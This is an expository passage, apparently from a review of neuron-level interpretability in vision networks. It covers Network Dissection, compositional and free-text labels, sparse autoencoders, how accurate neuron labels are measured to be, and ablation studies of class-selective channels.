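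The study can't show which network has more channels that match concepts, because Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the channels whose similarity score was above the average for their own layer. By design, this leaves a little over 300 of 768 channels in every transformer block. They note that a fixed cut-off would have given DINOv2 more concepts than the other networks. They also note that labelling single channels misses concepts that no one channel represents.

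This last limit may be serious in transformers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people rated channels and sparse-autoencoder features without knowing which were which, and found the features easier to interpret in every layer. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a small pilot in which the language model GPT-5.4 rated 100 random channels from 1 to 4 by how clearly four generated images shared a concept. The channels averaged 2.24, with a success rate of 28%, and features scored substantially higher. The pilot is weak evidence by itself because it depends on the image generator and one automatic rater, but it agrees with the human ratings.

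*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) looked for directions that match named concepts instead of using single channels. In convolutional networks, concepts for object parts lined up with the right places in the image. In ViT-B/16, a few concepts defined by colour or texture did too, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, but parts and poses did not. A score based on overlap, like IoU, could therefore miss a part that a transformer does represent.

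Colin and colleagues compared several transformers using sparse-autoencoder features. Participants studied a feature's strongest images, then clicked where they expected it to fire in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, a ViT-B trained on labelled images scored 86. Four newer general-purpose models of the same size class scored between 71 (DINOv2) and 79.7 (CLIP). Written descriptions of the features gave similar results.

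The scores did not correlate significantly with performance on classification or segmentation, though with only six models the study could have detected only a very strong correlation. They did correlate with how concentrated a feature's activity was within the image (a rank correlation of 0.91). Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar effect among single units in 2023 and found none. Both results may be right, because Colin and colleagues compared averages over whole models and did not use single channels, while Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual units.

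## Descriptions that need several concepts or several channels

Network Dissection gives each channel one concept, and it looks for each concept in one channel at a time. Both restrictions can hide what a network has learned. If a channel responds to water that isn't blue, or to both bookcases and fire stations, no single concept in Broden describes it. A concept may also depend on many channels, none of which matches it well on its own. Researchers have addressed the first problem by labeling channels with logical formulas and free text, and the second by combining channels.

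### Formulas as labels

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Network Dissection's threshold and IoU score but allowed a label to join several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Each concept is a mask, so a formula gives a mask too. For example, "water AND NOT blue" covers the pixels labeled "water" but not "blue". The following invented numbers, for a water channel and a bookcase channel that each fire on 1,000 pixels, show how a formula can raise the score.

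| Label | Pixels covered | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 5,000 | 600 | 5,400 | 0.11 |
| water AND NOT blue | 2,000 | 550 | 2,450 | 0.22 |
| bookcase | 2,000 | 300 | 2,700 | 0.11 |
| bookcase OR fire station | 2,800 | 550 | 3,250 | 0.17 |

Changing the water channel's description from "water" to "water AND NOT blue" removes 3,000 pixels of blue water, where the channel hardly fires. Changing the bookcase channel's description from "bookcase" to "bookcase OR fire station" adds 800 pixels of fire station, and the channel fires on 250 of them.

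There are far too many possible formulas to test them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps only the best candidates at each step:

1. Score every single concept, as Network Dissection does, and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using AND, OR and AND NOT, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best new formulas and repeat step 2 until they reach the maximum length.

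With 1,105 concepts, each round tests about 33,000 formulas.

Mu and Andreas used logical formulas of up to ten concepts to describe the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%, and longer formulas added little. Part of this gain is automatic, because a search that allows ten concepts also allows one. Joining concepts with OR also raises the maximum possible score. If a concept covers 0.05% of the pixels, a channel that fires on 0.5% of them can score at most 0.10 against it, but ten such concepts together could reach 1.00. A higher IoU from a longer formula is therefore weaker evidence than the same gain from a better single concept.

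Some formulas correct a label that is too narrow. Network Dissection would label channel 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, which included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17. So the channel responds to sports grounds in general.

Other formulas show a mixture. The best single concept for channel 21 was "bookcase", at 0.063, while "bookcase OR fire station OR book" scored 0.098. Mu and Andreas call a channel like this *polysemantic*, meaning that it fires for unrelated concepts. They inspected 128 randomly chosen channels and judged 31% of them polysemantic. The other 88 fell into three groups:

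- 50 had formulas of related words, such as types of tower.
- 28 had formulas of unrelated words for things that look alike. One example is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which describes a detector of vertical rails, a concept that Broden lacks.
- 10 detected a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue.

The detector of vertical rails shows why a list of unrelated words doesn't prove a mixture. Someone has to look at the images and decide whether they share a pattern, and people may disagree. For instance, channel 21's ten-concept formula also includes "garage door", and a sceptic could argue that shelves and slatted doors share a pattern of horizontal lines.

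Formulas also raise the count of unique detectors. With single concepts, only 42% of the labels in this layer belonged to just one channel, and 15 channels were all labeled "pool table". With formulas of up to three concepts, 97% of the labels were unique, so the count mostly reflects how many channels the layer has.

Mu and Andreas checked some formulas by editing images. One channel with a large weight for the scene "swimming hole" responded to water that isn't blue. When they made the water in a swimming-hole photograph blue, several networks changed their prediction to "grotto". The label "water" alone would not have suggested this. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room" on the ResNet-18 but not on all the other networks. These cases were hand-picked, so they show that a formula can predict a network's mistakes but not how often it does.

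### How good the search is

Beam search can miss the best formula because it may drop a partial formula that scores poorly but would score well with one more concept. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that always finds the best formula of up to three concepts. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the best score each partial formula could reach by adding concepts, and drops any whose upper bound is below another's lower bound. The search took about 96 minutes per channel on Broden, roughly as long as the original beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that testing every formula would take about 400 million hours.

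On Broden, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of the channels in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The best formulas scored only slightly higher, though. For the ResNet channels where beam search had missed them, the mean IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077. The search is therefore not the main reason that compositional labels score low.

Descriptions with equal scores can still imply different things about a channel. For one channel, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the channel ignores ball pits in dining rooms. This couldn't be checked because the data set has no images of ball pits in dining rooms. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exclusion only to flowers, where images exist to support it.

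### Formulas for weaker activations

Like Network Dissection, the 2020 method describes only the top 0.5% of a channel's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each channel's non-zero activations into five ranges using k-means, an algorithm that groups similar values, and searched for the best three-concept formula for each range. To speed up the search, they estimated each formula's highest possible IoU from the rough position and size of its concepts, and calculated the exact IoU only for promising formulas. This cut the number of exact calculations from about 39,700 to 129 per search, and the time per channel from over an hour to less than two minutes.

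In the lowest activation range, the formulas were mostly lists of colours and very common things, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and many channels shared the same formulas. Untrained networks produced this kind of formula in every range. La Rosa and colleagues therefore treat these as default labels, which the search returns when the activations match no particular concept. In a ResNet-18, 93% of the lowest ranges and 37% of the second-lowest had default labels, but almost none of the higher ranges did.

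The default labels also had the best scores. The mean IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest, probably because the lowest range covers large areas, which overlap easily with common colours. A high IoU in one range can therefore mean less than a low IoU in another.

Channels often detected more specific things at higher activation ranges. Channel 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Other channels detected unrelated things in different ranges, such as channel 368, whose formulas included windmills, closets and amusement parks. After inspecting 128 channels, La Rosa and colleagues estimated that about 85% are polysemantic over their whole range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest activations. The two figures are based on different standards. La Rosa and colleagues counted a channel as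 polysemantic unless the labels of all five ranges were related, a judgement they describe as subjective. Still, a label for the top 0.5% of activations leaves out much of what many channels respond to.

### Open lists of concepts

Formulas still need outlines of every concept. The 2020 version of Network Dissection got them from a segmentation model, but only for concepts the model was trained on. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) used an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which is meant to outline any concept the user types in.

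They first tested the segmentation model on ADE20K, a set of scene photographs with human outlines, so that they could compare its outlines with the human ones. For the strongest activations of a scene-trained ResNet-18, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones. The labels agreed less well than the scores, with the two approaches sharing only 56% of their labels in that range. Many of the differences were harmless, such as "video player" for "CD player", but the segmentation model also made real mistakes, such as calling vertical tanks arcade machines.

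The method is more useful where no outlines exist. La Rosa and Gilpin dissected a network that identifies bird species, using a list of species, colours and body parts. For the strongest activations, the mean IoU was 0.077, compared with 0.052 when they used ADE20K and its human outlines. One of the best-matching ADE20K concepts was "pool table", which is irrelevant to birds. When 100 people rated the labels' relevance to the task from 1 to 5, the average was 4.30 with the bird concepts and 1.51 with ADE20K. Much of that difference comes from the choice of concepts, and the method is meant to let users make that choice without drawing outlines.

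A user can also add a concept that seems to be missing. The images for one channel in the scene network suggested shop windows, which aren't on ADE20K's list, and the channel's formula consisted of terms such as "trade name" and "brand". When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the search included them in the formula and the IoU rose. The search leaves out added concepts that don't fit, because it keeps only what improves the overlap.

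### Labels in free text

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, did without outlines altogether. Their method, which supplied the labels in the earlier comparison of vision transformers, relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers that are similar when the two fit. It has three steps:

1. Use CLIP to score how well each of the 20,000 most common English words fits every image in a collection.
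2. Run the same images through the network under study and average each channel's activation map to get one number per image.
3. Give the channel the word whose scores best match its activations across the images.

The images need no labels, and anyone can change the word list. All the channels in five layers of a ResNet-50 took four minutes.

The averaging in step 2 discards where the channel fired. A 14×14 map with the value 196 at one node and zeros elsewhere has the same average as a map with the value 1 at every node. If a channel fires on the runway in photographs of airplanes, the method may therefore label it "airplane", although the channel never fires on an airplane. Network Dissection could catch this error, because the overlap with the airplane's outline would be small. The basic method also gives each channel only one label, which can hide that the channel responds to several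 concepts. Oikarinen and Weng also acknowledge that the method sometimes picks a higher-level concept than a channel warrants.

Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). It generates a phrase instead of choosing one from a list, and was trained on human descriptions of channels in networks such as AlexNet and ResNet. According to *DeViL* (2023), a later method trained on the same data, the dataset has over 50,000 descriptions. For each channel, annotators saw the 15 images that activated it most, with everything masked except the regions where it fired. MILAN therefore keeps some information about location, which CLIP-Dissect discards.

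For a channel with the top images E, MILAN chooses the description d with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

as *MAMI* (2024), an extension of the method, writes it. The first term measures how likely people would be to describe these images with d, and the second how common d is as a description in general. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.2 for these images and 0.1 overall, while "dog faces" has 0.1 and 0.005. "Animals" is the likelier description, but it is only twice as likely as usual, and "dog faces" is 20 times as likely, so MILAN chooses "dog faces". CLIP-Dissect's matching score includes a similar penalty for words that fit images in general.

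MILAN's weakness is that it depends on the descriptions it learned from, so applying it to medical scans, for instance, would probably require new ones. In a comparison by Oikarinen and Weng, its descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too general or wrong. This is modest evidence, because they were evaluating a competitor to their own method and looked only at the five images that activated each channel most strongly.

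Free text also has no built-in check. Mu and Andreas point out that a formula comes with an IoU that anyone can recalculate, while a text description comes from another neural network that may make mistakes. The CLIP-Dissect label "nursery", for example, doesn't show which part of the picture the channel detects. But free text can describe concepts that nobody has outlined in images.

### Concepts that need several channels

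All these methods start with a channel and look for words to describe it, whereas Net2Vec starts with a concept and looks for the channels that represent it. Fong and Vedaldi's reason was that a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts needed to interpret a complex scene, so at least some concepts must depend on combinations of channels. The rotation experiment had tested only random combinations, not ones chosen to fit a concept.

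For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi learned one weight per channel and predicted the concept's mask as

$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

The bracket is 1 where channel k exceeds its Network Dissection threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and a position belongs to the predicted mask if that number is above ½, which happens when the sum is positive. Negative weights let some channels count against the concept. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a dog-face channel, 1 for a fur channel and −3 for a cat-face channel. Fur next to a dog's face gives 3 and counts as dog, while fur next to a cat's face gives −2 and doesn't. Choosing a single channel is the special case where all other weights are zero.

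Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on training images and compared the masks with human outlines on separate validation images. In every layer of an AlexNet trained on objects, combinations matched the outlines better on average than the best single channel. For some colours, combinations scored up to four times higher, even though a colour seems simple enough for one channel. Combinations were also better at predicting whether an image contained a concept.

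To see how many channels a concept needs, they kept only the channels with the largest weights and learned new weights for those. In the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, the masks were best with about 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For materials and parts, adding more channels made the masks worse. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later used the 16-channel version as one of its baselines.

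These gains were measured on separate validation images, so they aren't just the result of fitting many weights to the same pictures. But the labels guided the fitting, so a good combination shows that the layer contains the information, not that the network itself combines those channels that way. Fong and Vedaldi also found that many channels help represent several concepts, which agrees with the mixtures that Mu and Andreas found by starting from individual units instead of concepts.

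### Sparse autoencoders

If a network has more concepts to represent than channels, it can give each concept its own direction in the space of channel values, though the directions then overlap. For example, with two channels and three concepts, "tree" could have the values (1, 0), "lamp" (0, 1) and "dog" (0.71, 0.71). Channel 1 then fires for trees and dogs, and channel 2 for lamps and dogs, so both look polysemantic. The three concepts are still easy to tell apart if only one occurs at a time. This explanation of polysemantic channels is called superposition.

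A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions without any labels. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form. The autoencoder takes the list x of all channel values at one position and calculates a longer list h of feature values, from which it rebuilds x:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

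$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first part is the error in reconstructing x. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the feature values, and it pushes most of those values to zero. Each column of W_D has length 1 and is the direction of one feature.

In the example, an autoencoder could have a feature for each of the three directions. It could then rebuild a dog's values (0.71, 0.71) exactly by setting either "tree" and "lamp" to 0.71 each or "dog" to 1. The feature values add up to 1.41 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the penalty favours the single feature "dog". But for the same reason, if trees and lamps often occurred together in the training images, the penalty could favour a feature for the pair, even if people see them as separate things.

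*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the method to patch activations in a vision transformer. Each feature has one value per patch, as a channel does, so the methods that label channels can also label features. The method finds directions before they have names, the reverse of Net2Vec. Someone still has to name them by comparing them with outlines, writing descriptions or looking at images. The human ratings mentioned earlier suggest that this step is easier for features than for channels.

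A feature that accurately detects part of a region can still score poorly on overlap with the outline of the whole region. *Med-SegLens* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two networks that outline brain tumours in MRI scans, and labelled the features automatically. Each type of tumour or tissue had several features, which differed in location, size and shape. If five features each fired on a different fifth of a tumour region and nowhere else, each would have an IoU of 0.2 with the whole region. Joined with OR, as in a compositional formula, they would score 1.00.

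Network Dissection's threshold is also a problem for sparse features. It keeps the top 0.5% of a channel's values, but a sparse feature may be above zero at fewer than 0.5% of positions. The threshold would then be zero, and a mask of all values at or above zero would cover every image. A simple fix is to count only values above zero, as Mu and Andreas did when they applied their method to a network that compares sentences.

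La Rosa and Gilpin left sparse autoencoders out of their 2025 comparison of open-vocabulary labels because a fair test of overlap would have needed substantial adaptation. Detector counts would also be hard to compare, because wider layers tend to have more detectors and the researcher chooses how many features an autoencoder has.

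## How accurate the labels are

Network Dissection and its successors label each channel with the description that fits it best, but the best fit can still be poor. A reader who sees the label "bus" will probably assume that the channel fires on most buses and little else. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* and concluded that image classifiers have no object detectors in their hidden layers.

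### Monarch butterflies in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues took most of their evidence from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded activations in its last three hidden layers. They analysed 233 of the 256 channels in conv5, 2,738 of the 4,096 units in fc6 and 2,239 of the 4,096 in fc7. Because fc6 and fc7 are fully connected, each of their units has one value per image instead of a map.

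Researchers had used different measures of how selective a unit is, and Gale and colleagues applied several of them to the same units.

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Precision | The share of the unit's 60 most activating images that belong to one category |
| CCMAS (class-conditional mean activation selectivity) | The mean activation on a category minus the mean on all other images, divided by the sum of the two means |
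| Recall with perfect precision | The share of a category's images that activate the unit more than any image outside the category |
| Maximum informedness | Recall + specificity − 1, at the category and threshold where this is highest |

Specificity is the share of images outside the category that stay below the threshold. The precision measure approximates the one from the 2014 scene study, but uses ImageNet's categories instead of names from crowd workers.

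The measures gave very different results. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall with perfect precision for any unit in the network was 0.08, for unit fc7.255, which had a precision of 0.97 for Monarch butterflies. At least one image of something other than a Monarch activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did. No unit was a "grandmother cell", meaning one that responds more strongly to every image of a category than to any other image.

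Unit fc6.1199 shows how high precision can mislead. Monarchs made up 59 of the 60 images that activated it most, or 98%, so it easily passes the 75% criterion of 2014. But those 59 are fewer than 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the data set. The others are spread over the unit's whole activation range, and 72 didn't activate it at all.

Gale and colleagues also tested units with generated images instead of photographs. For each unit, they had an image generator make 100 pictures that activate it as strongly as possible, and asked five or six people whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the raters said yes for 4.3% of the channels in conv5 and 3.1% of the units in fc6, compared with 59.3% of the units in the output layer, where training assigns each unit to one category. The conv5 and fc6 figures are low partly because raters had to answer "no" if the pictures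 shared only a colour, shape or texture. When raters did agree on an object for a conv5 channel, it matched the category of the channel's most activating photograph only 34% of the time.

### Three "bus" channels

To see whether newer networks do better, Gale and colleagues picked the channel with the highest "bus" score in each of three networks that Network Dissection had already labelled. They chose buses because ImageNet has three bus categories (school bus, trolleybus and minibus), which makes the label easy to test.

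| Network | Trained on | Buses among the top 60 images | Mean activation on buses | Mean activation on other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Objects | 0% | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet | Scenes | 27% | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16 | Scenes | 53% | 157.6 | 15.2 |

On average, all three channels respond three to ten times more strongly to buses than to other things, but none reaches the 75% criterion. The strongest activations of the object-trained GoogLeNet's channel all come from other categories, so "bus" is a poor description of what activates it most. "Bus" can still be the label with the highest IoU, because a channel can pass the 0.04 cut-off for a rare concept even if only a small share of its activation falls on that concept.

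The mismatch may come partly from testing on different images. Network Dissection scored the channels against Broden's outlines, while ImageNet assigns each photograph to a single category. A channel that fires on a bus in a photograph labelled "traffic light" is therefore counted as wrong. This can hardly explain a precision of zero, but it could matter for the VGG-16 channel, whose 53% is far above chance. Three of ImageNet's thousand categories are buses, so the precision expected by chance is about 0.3%. Three channels are also a small sample, although picking the best match for "bus" in each network should have favoured Network Dissection.

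### Why most firings can be wrong

AlexNet's unit 3290 had the highest informedness of any unit, 0.91, again for Monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that its false-alarm rate was above 99% and that no unit had a rate below 96%. They define the rate as the proportion of items outside the category that are above the threshold, which makes it sound as if the unit fired on nearly everything.

The informedness score rules it out. Recall can't exceed 1, so an informedness of 0.91 requires a specificity of at least 0.91, which means that the unit fires on at most 9% of the images that don't show Monarchs. The 99% must be the share of the unit's firings that are wrong, and Gale and colleagues do explain it that way elsewhere in the paper. (The formula they print for recall is actually the formula for precision. With that formula, a unit that is wrong 99% of the time could not score above 0.01, so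 it must be a slip.)

Both figures can be high because Monarchs are rare. There are 1,241 of them among 721,536 images, and 9% of the other 720,295 images is about 64,800. Even if the unit fired on every Monarch, up to 98% of its firings would be on something else. The published "above 99%" therefore seems slightly too high, but the conclusion is the same.

The general relation follows from counting. If a concept appears in a share p of the images, and a unit fires on a share r of the images with the concept and a share f of those without it, then

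$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The values r and f describe the unit at a given threshold. The precision also depends on p, which describes the collection of images.

Bau and colleagues (2020) illustrated a detector with channel 150, which detects airplanes in a scene-trained VGG-16. On ImageNet, where two of the 1,000 categories are airplanes, the channel's balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) is 85.6%, equivalent to an informedness of 0.71. By this measure, it is well below unit 3290, the most selective unit in a study that found no detectors, which scored 0.91. The comparison is rough because unit 3290 was picked as the best of thousands of units.

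Suppose channel 150 is right 85.6% of the time, both on images with airplanes and on images without them. In 100,000 ImageNet photographs spread evenly over the categories, 200 show airplanes. The channel fires on 171 of these and on 14.4% of the other 99,800, or about 14,370. Only about 1.2% of the images it fires on therefore show airplanes. The table repeats the calculation for other collections and includes, for comparison, a stricter channel that fires on only 1% of the images without airplanes.

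| Share of images with airplanes | Firings that are airplanes, f = 14.4% | Firings that are airplanes, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.6% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 39.8% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 46.4% |
| 0.2% | 1.2% | 14.6% |

So Bau and colleagues can be right that the channel distinguishes airplanes from other things even though, as Gale and colleagues could correctly point out, almost nothing it fires on is an airplane. Even the stricter channel would be wrong most of the times it fired on ImageNet, yet few people would object to calling it an airplane detector.

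The units Gale and colleagues tested have no threshold at which they fire on most of a category and on little else. Maximum informedness gives recall and specificity equal weight, so for a rare category it tends to select a low threshold, which produces many wrong firings. A higher threshold avoids them, but then the units miss most of the category. When the threshold for fc6.1199 is just below its 60 strongest images, only 2% of the unit's firings are wrong, but it fires on only 5% of the Monarch butterflies. Requiring perfect precision is harsh, since one mislabelled photograph among 720,000 can ruin the score, but Gale and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the firings to be wrong.

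Gale and colleagues' results support the claim that the hidden units they tested are poor classifiers for ImageNet's categories, but not the broader claim that hidden layers contain no object detectors. The tests on AlexNet compared units only with ImageNet's categories, which are often narrow. A channel that fires on every dog would do badly against each single breed, though "dog" would be an accurate label. In the experiment with generated pictures, all raters agreed on "dogs" for channel 183 of conv5, but the ImageNet category of its most activating photograph was "flat-coated retriever", and its CCMAS was highest for "monitor". For the two newer architectures, Gale and colleagues relied on units that others had already picked out.

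### What "detector" should require

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. At one extreme, only a grandmother cell would count. A more moderate standard requires a threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They explain the second condition as firing "more often" on the category than on other categories, which could refer to the number of firings or to the rate. Unit 3290 fails if it refers to the number, because its false alarms far outnumber its hits, but passes easily if it refers to the rate, since it fires on at least 91% of Monarchs and at most 9% of everything else.

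The right measure of accuracy depends on how the label will be used. To judge from a strong activation whether an image contains the concept, a reader needs the label's precision, measured on images where the concept is as common as it will be in use. A reader who wants to know which inputs drive a unit can instead use the rates at which it activates strongly on images with and without the concept. No single number covers both uses, so a claim that a unit detects a concept should include its precision and recall at a stated threshold, and how common the concept was in the test images.

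Network Dissection requires much less for a channel to count as a "detector". It also limits how precise a channel can be, because it sets every channel to fire on the same share of pixels. Channel 150 fires on 1% of all pixels, and airplanes probably cover less than that. If they cover between 0.1% and 0.5%, the channel's IoU of 9.0% means that only about 9% to 12% of its highly active pixels lie on an airplane. A higher threshold for this channel might well raise that share.

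Most single units may not meet even the moderate standard. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of networks for tabular data, notes that superposition often makes one neuron encode several concepts. Whichever of these concepts the label names, the neuron will also fire on inputs where that concept is absent.

### Which measures can spot a bad label

Gale and colleagues showed that measures disagree. To find out which ones to trust, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures on labels they had deliberately made worse (*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*).

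They swap Gale and colleagues' names for the two measures, calling precision "recall" and recall "precision". The text below uses Gale and colleagues' names.

The example of a neuron that fires only on pets uses six images, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
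| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision can't rule out "animal", and recall can't rule out "dog" or "cat". Only IoU singles out the right label.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two kinds of error into tests. The *missing labels test* deletes a random half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds the label to random images until twice as many images have it, which makes the concept too broad. A useful measure should give a lower score after either change. The researchers ran the tests on real neurons in eight settings across vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of the neurons in each version of both tests.

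Five of the 18 metrics passed: IoU, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. F1 always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, because it equals 2 × IoU / (IoU + 1). Raters in 2014 and in the human check of Network Dissection's labels judged each label by the top images alone. This amounts to measuring precision, which failed the extra labels test for every neuron.

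The 85.6% for the airplane channel also comes from a measure that failed the missing labels test. Bau and colleagues used balanced accuracy with the concept as the truth and the neuron as the prediction. If a unit fires on every image in ImageNet's two airplane categories, "airliner" and "warplane", and on nothing else, the label "airplane" has a balanced accuracy of 100%. With the label "airliner", balanced accuracy falls only to 99.95%, because recall is still 100% and the unit wrongly fires on just one of the other 999 categories. Yet half of the unit's firings are now on images that the label doesn't cover, and IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Maximum informedness has the same weakness as balanced accuracy, since it is twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

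Rare concepts caused most of the failures in the simulations. When a concept appeared in more than 10% of the images, every measure except precision could detect the extra labels. As the concept became rarer, measures such as plain accuracy and AUC no longer detected them, because images without the concept far outnumbered those with it. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Most concepts in Broden are rare by this standard, so the choice of measure matters a lot for Network Dissection.

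Passing the tests is a minimum requirement. It shows that IoU drops when a label is too broad or too narrow, but not that an IoU of 0.04 is high enough to trust. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on units with a known function, mostly output units, by checking whether correct labels scored higher than incorrect ones. Correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and precision 0.67, where 1 is perfect. They attribute IoU's lower score than correlation to its threshold, which discards information and can't suit every unit. Hidden units may behave differently from output units, so the ranking is less certain for the channels that Network Dissection labels.

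### Checks in newer work

Some recent studies still confirm labels with a test that ignores how often a neuron fires on other images. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) examined 64 neurons in a scene classifier and counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of images of the concept activated the neuron. This test measures only recall, so a neuron that fires on every image would pass. The study confirmed the labels of 32 neurons. One of them, labelled "snowy_mountain", fired on 95% of the images of snowy mountains but also on 53% of the other images. If 1% of a collection showed snowy mountains, fewer than 2% of the images that activated this neuron would show them. The study also found that activations were statistically significantly higher for the target images in 29 of the 32 neurons, but a neuron can pass this second test and still fire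 on a great many wrong images, as the "bus" channels show.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use the activation rate to filter labels that come from top images. For one neuron near the end of a ResNet-18, the labels from the top images were "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat, which suggests that the beards appeared in the top images by chance. This check catches such coincidences well, but it can't show whether a label is too narrow, because images of poodles alone might activate the neuron just as reliably as images of curly coats in general.

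*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports a neuron's mean activation on pictures that an image generator made from the label, but warns that this "does not assess specificity", since a neuron may fire strongly on many prompts. It therefore adds an AUC, which compares the generated pictures with random images, and a correlation on real images. The AUC shares a problem with other tests on generated pictures. The random images count as negatives even if some of them contain the concept, so the concept's labels are incomplete from the start, and this version of AUC hardly changes when labels are missing. The correlation avoids this problem by using a model that matches images with text to estimate how strongly the concept is present in each real image.

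Correlation with human judgements would be more convincing, but people would have to judge every image in a large collection. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking a single label this way costs about $600 with three raters per image. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk also make mistakes in about 13% of cases, which matters more when a concept is rare. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a concept, a rater with this error rate marks about 9 of them and about 129 of the other 990. Most of the marked images then don't contain the concept, for the same reason that most firings of the airplane channel are wrong.

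Two changes cut the cost of the planned comparison from $108,000 to $720. First, raters mostly saw images where the neuron was strongly active and an image–text model predicted the concept, and the correlation was then corrected for this uneven sampling. This gave about the same accuracy with a thirtieth of the images. Second, to account for rater errors, Bayes' rule was used to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1% and raters who err 13% of the time, one "yes" raises the probability only to 6%, and three out of three raise it to 75%. A simple majority vote would count the concept as present in both cases.

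In that comparison, which covered neurons in two vision models, Linear Explanations gave the best descriptions. This method describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × "dog" + 2 × "cat". Oikarinen and Weng developed the method themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The result does fit the evidence on mixed channels, because a weighted sum can describe a neuron that responds strongly to one concept and moderately to another, which a single label like "bus" cannot.

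## Whether the network relies on the labelled channels

A channel can match "tree" well even if the later layers hardly use its output. Researchers test this reliance directly by ablation, setting the channel to zero on every image and measuring what the network can no longer do. They disagreed for several years about what such tests show, partly because they measured different things.

### Removing class-selective channels

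Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that prefer one class matter more than others. They tested a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they treated a whole channel as one unit. They removed a unit by fixing its value at zero, because fixing it at its average harmed the network's performance more.

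They measured each unit's selectivity with an index that is almost the same as Gale and colleagues' CCMAS. The index is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most minus its mean activation on all the other classes, divided by the sum of the two means. It is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues then compared each unit's selectivity with how much the network's test error (loss) rose when they removed the unit. In the digit network the rank correlation was 0.095, so selective units mattered barely more than others. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so selective channels mattered less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, too, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

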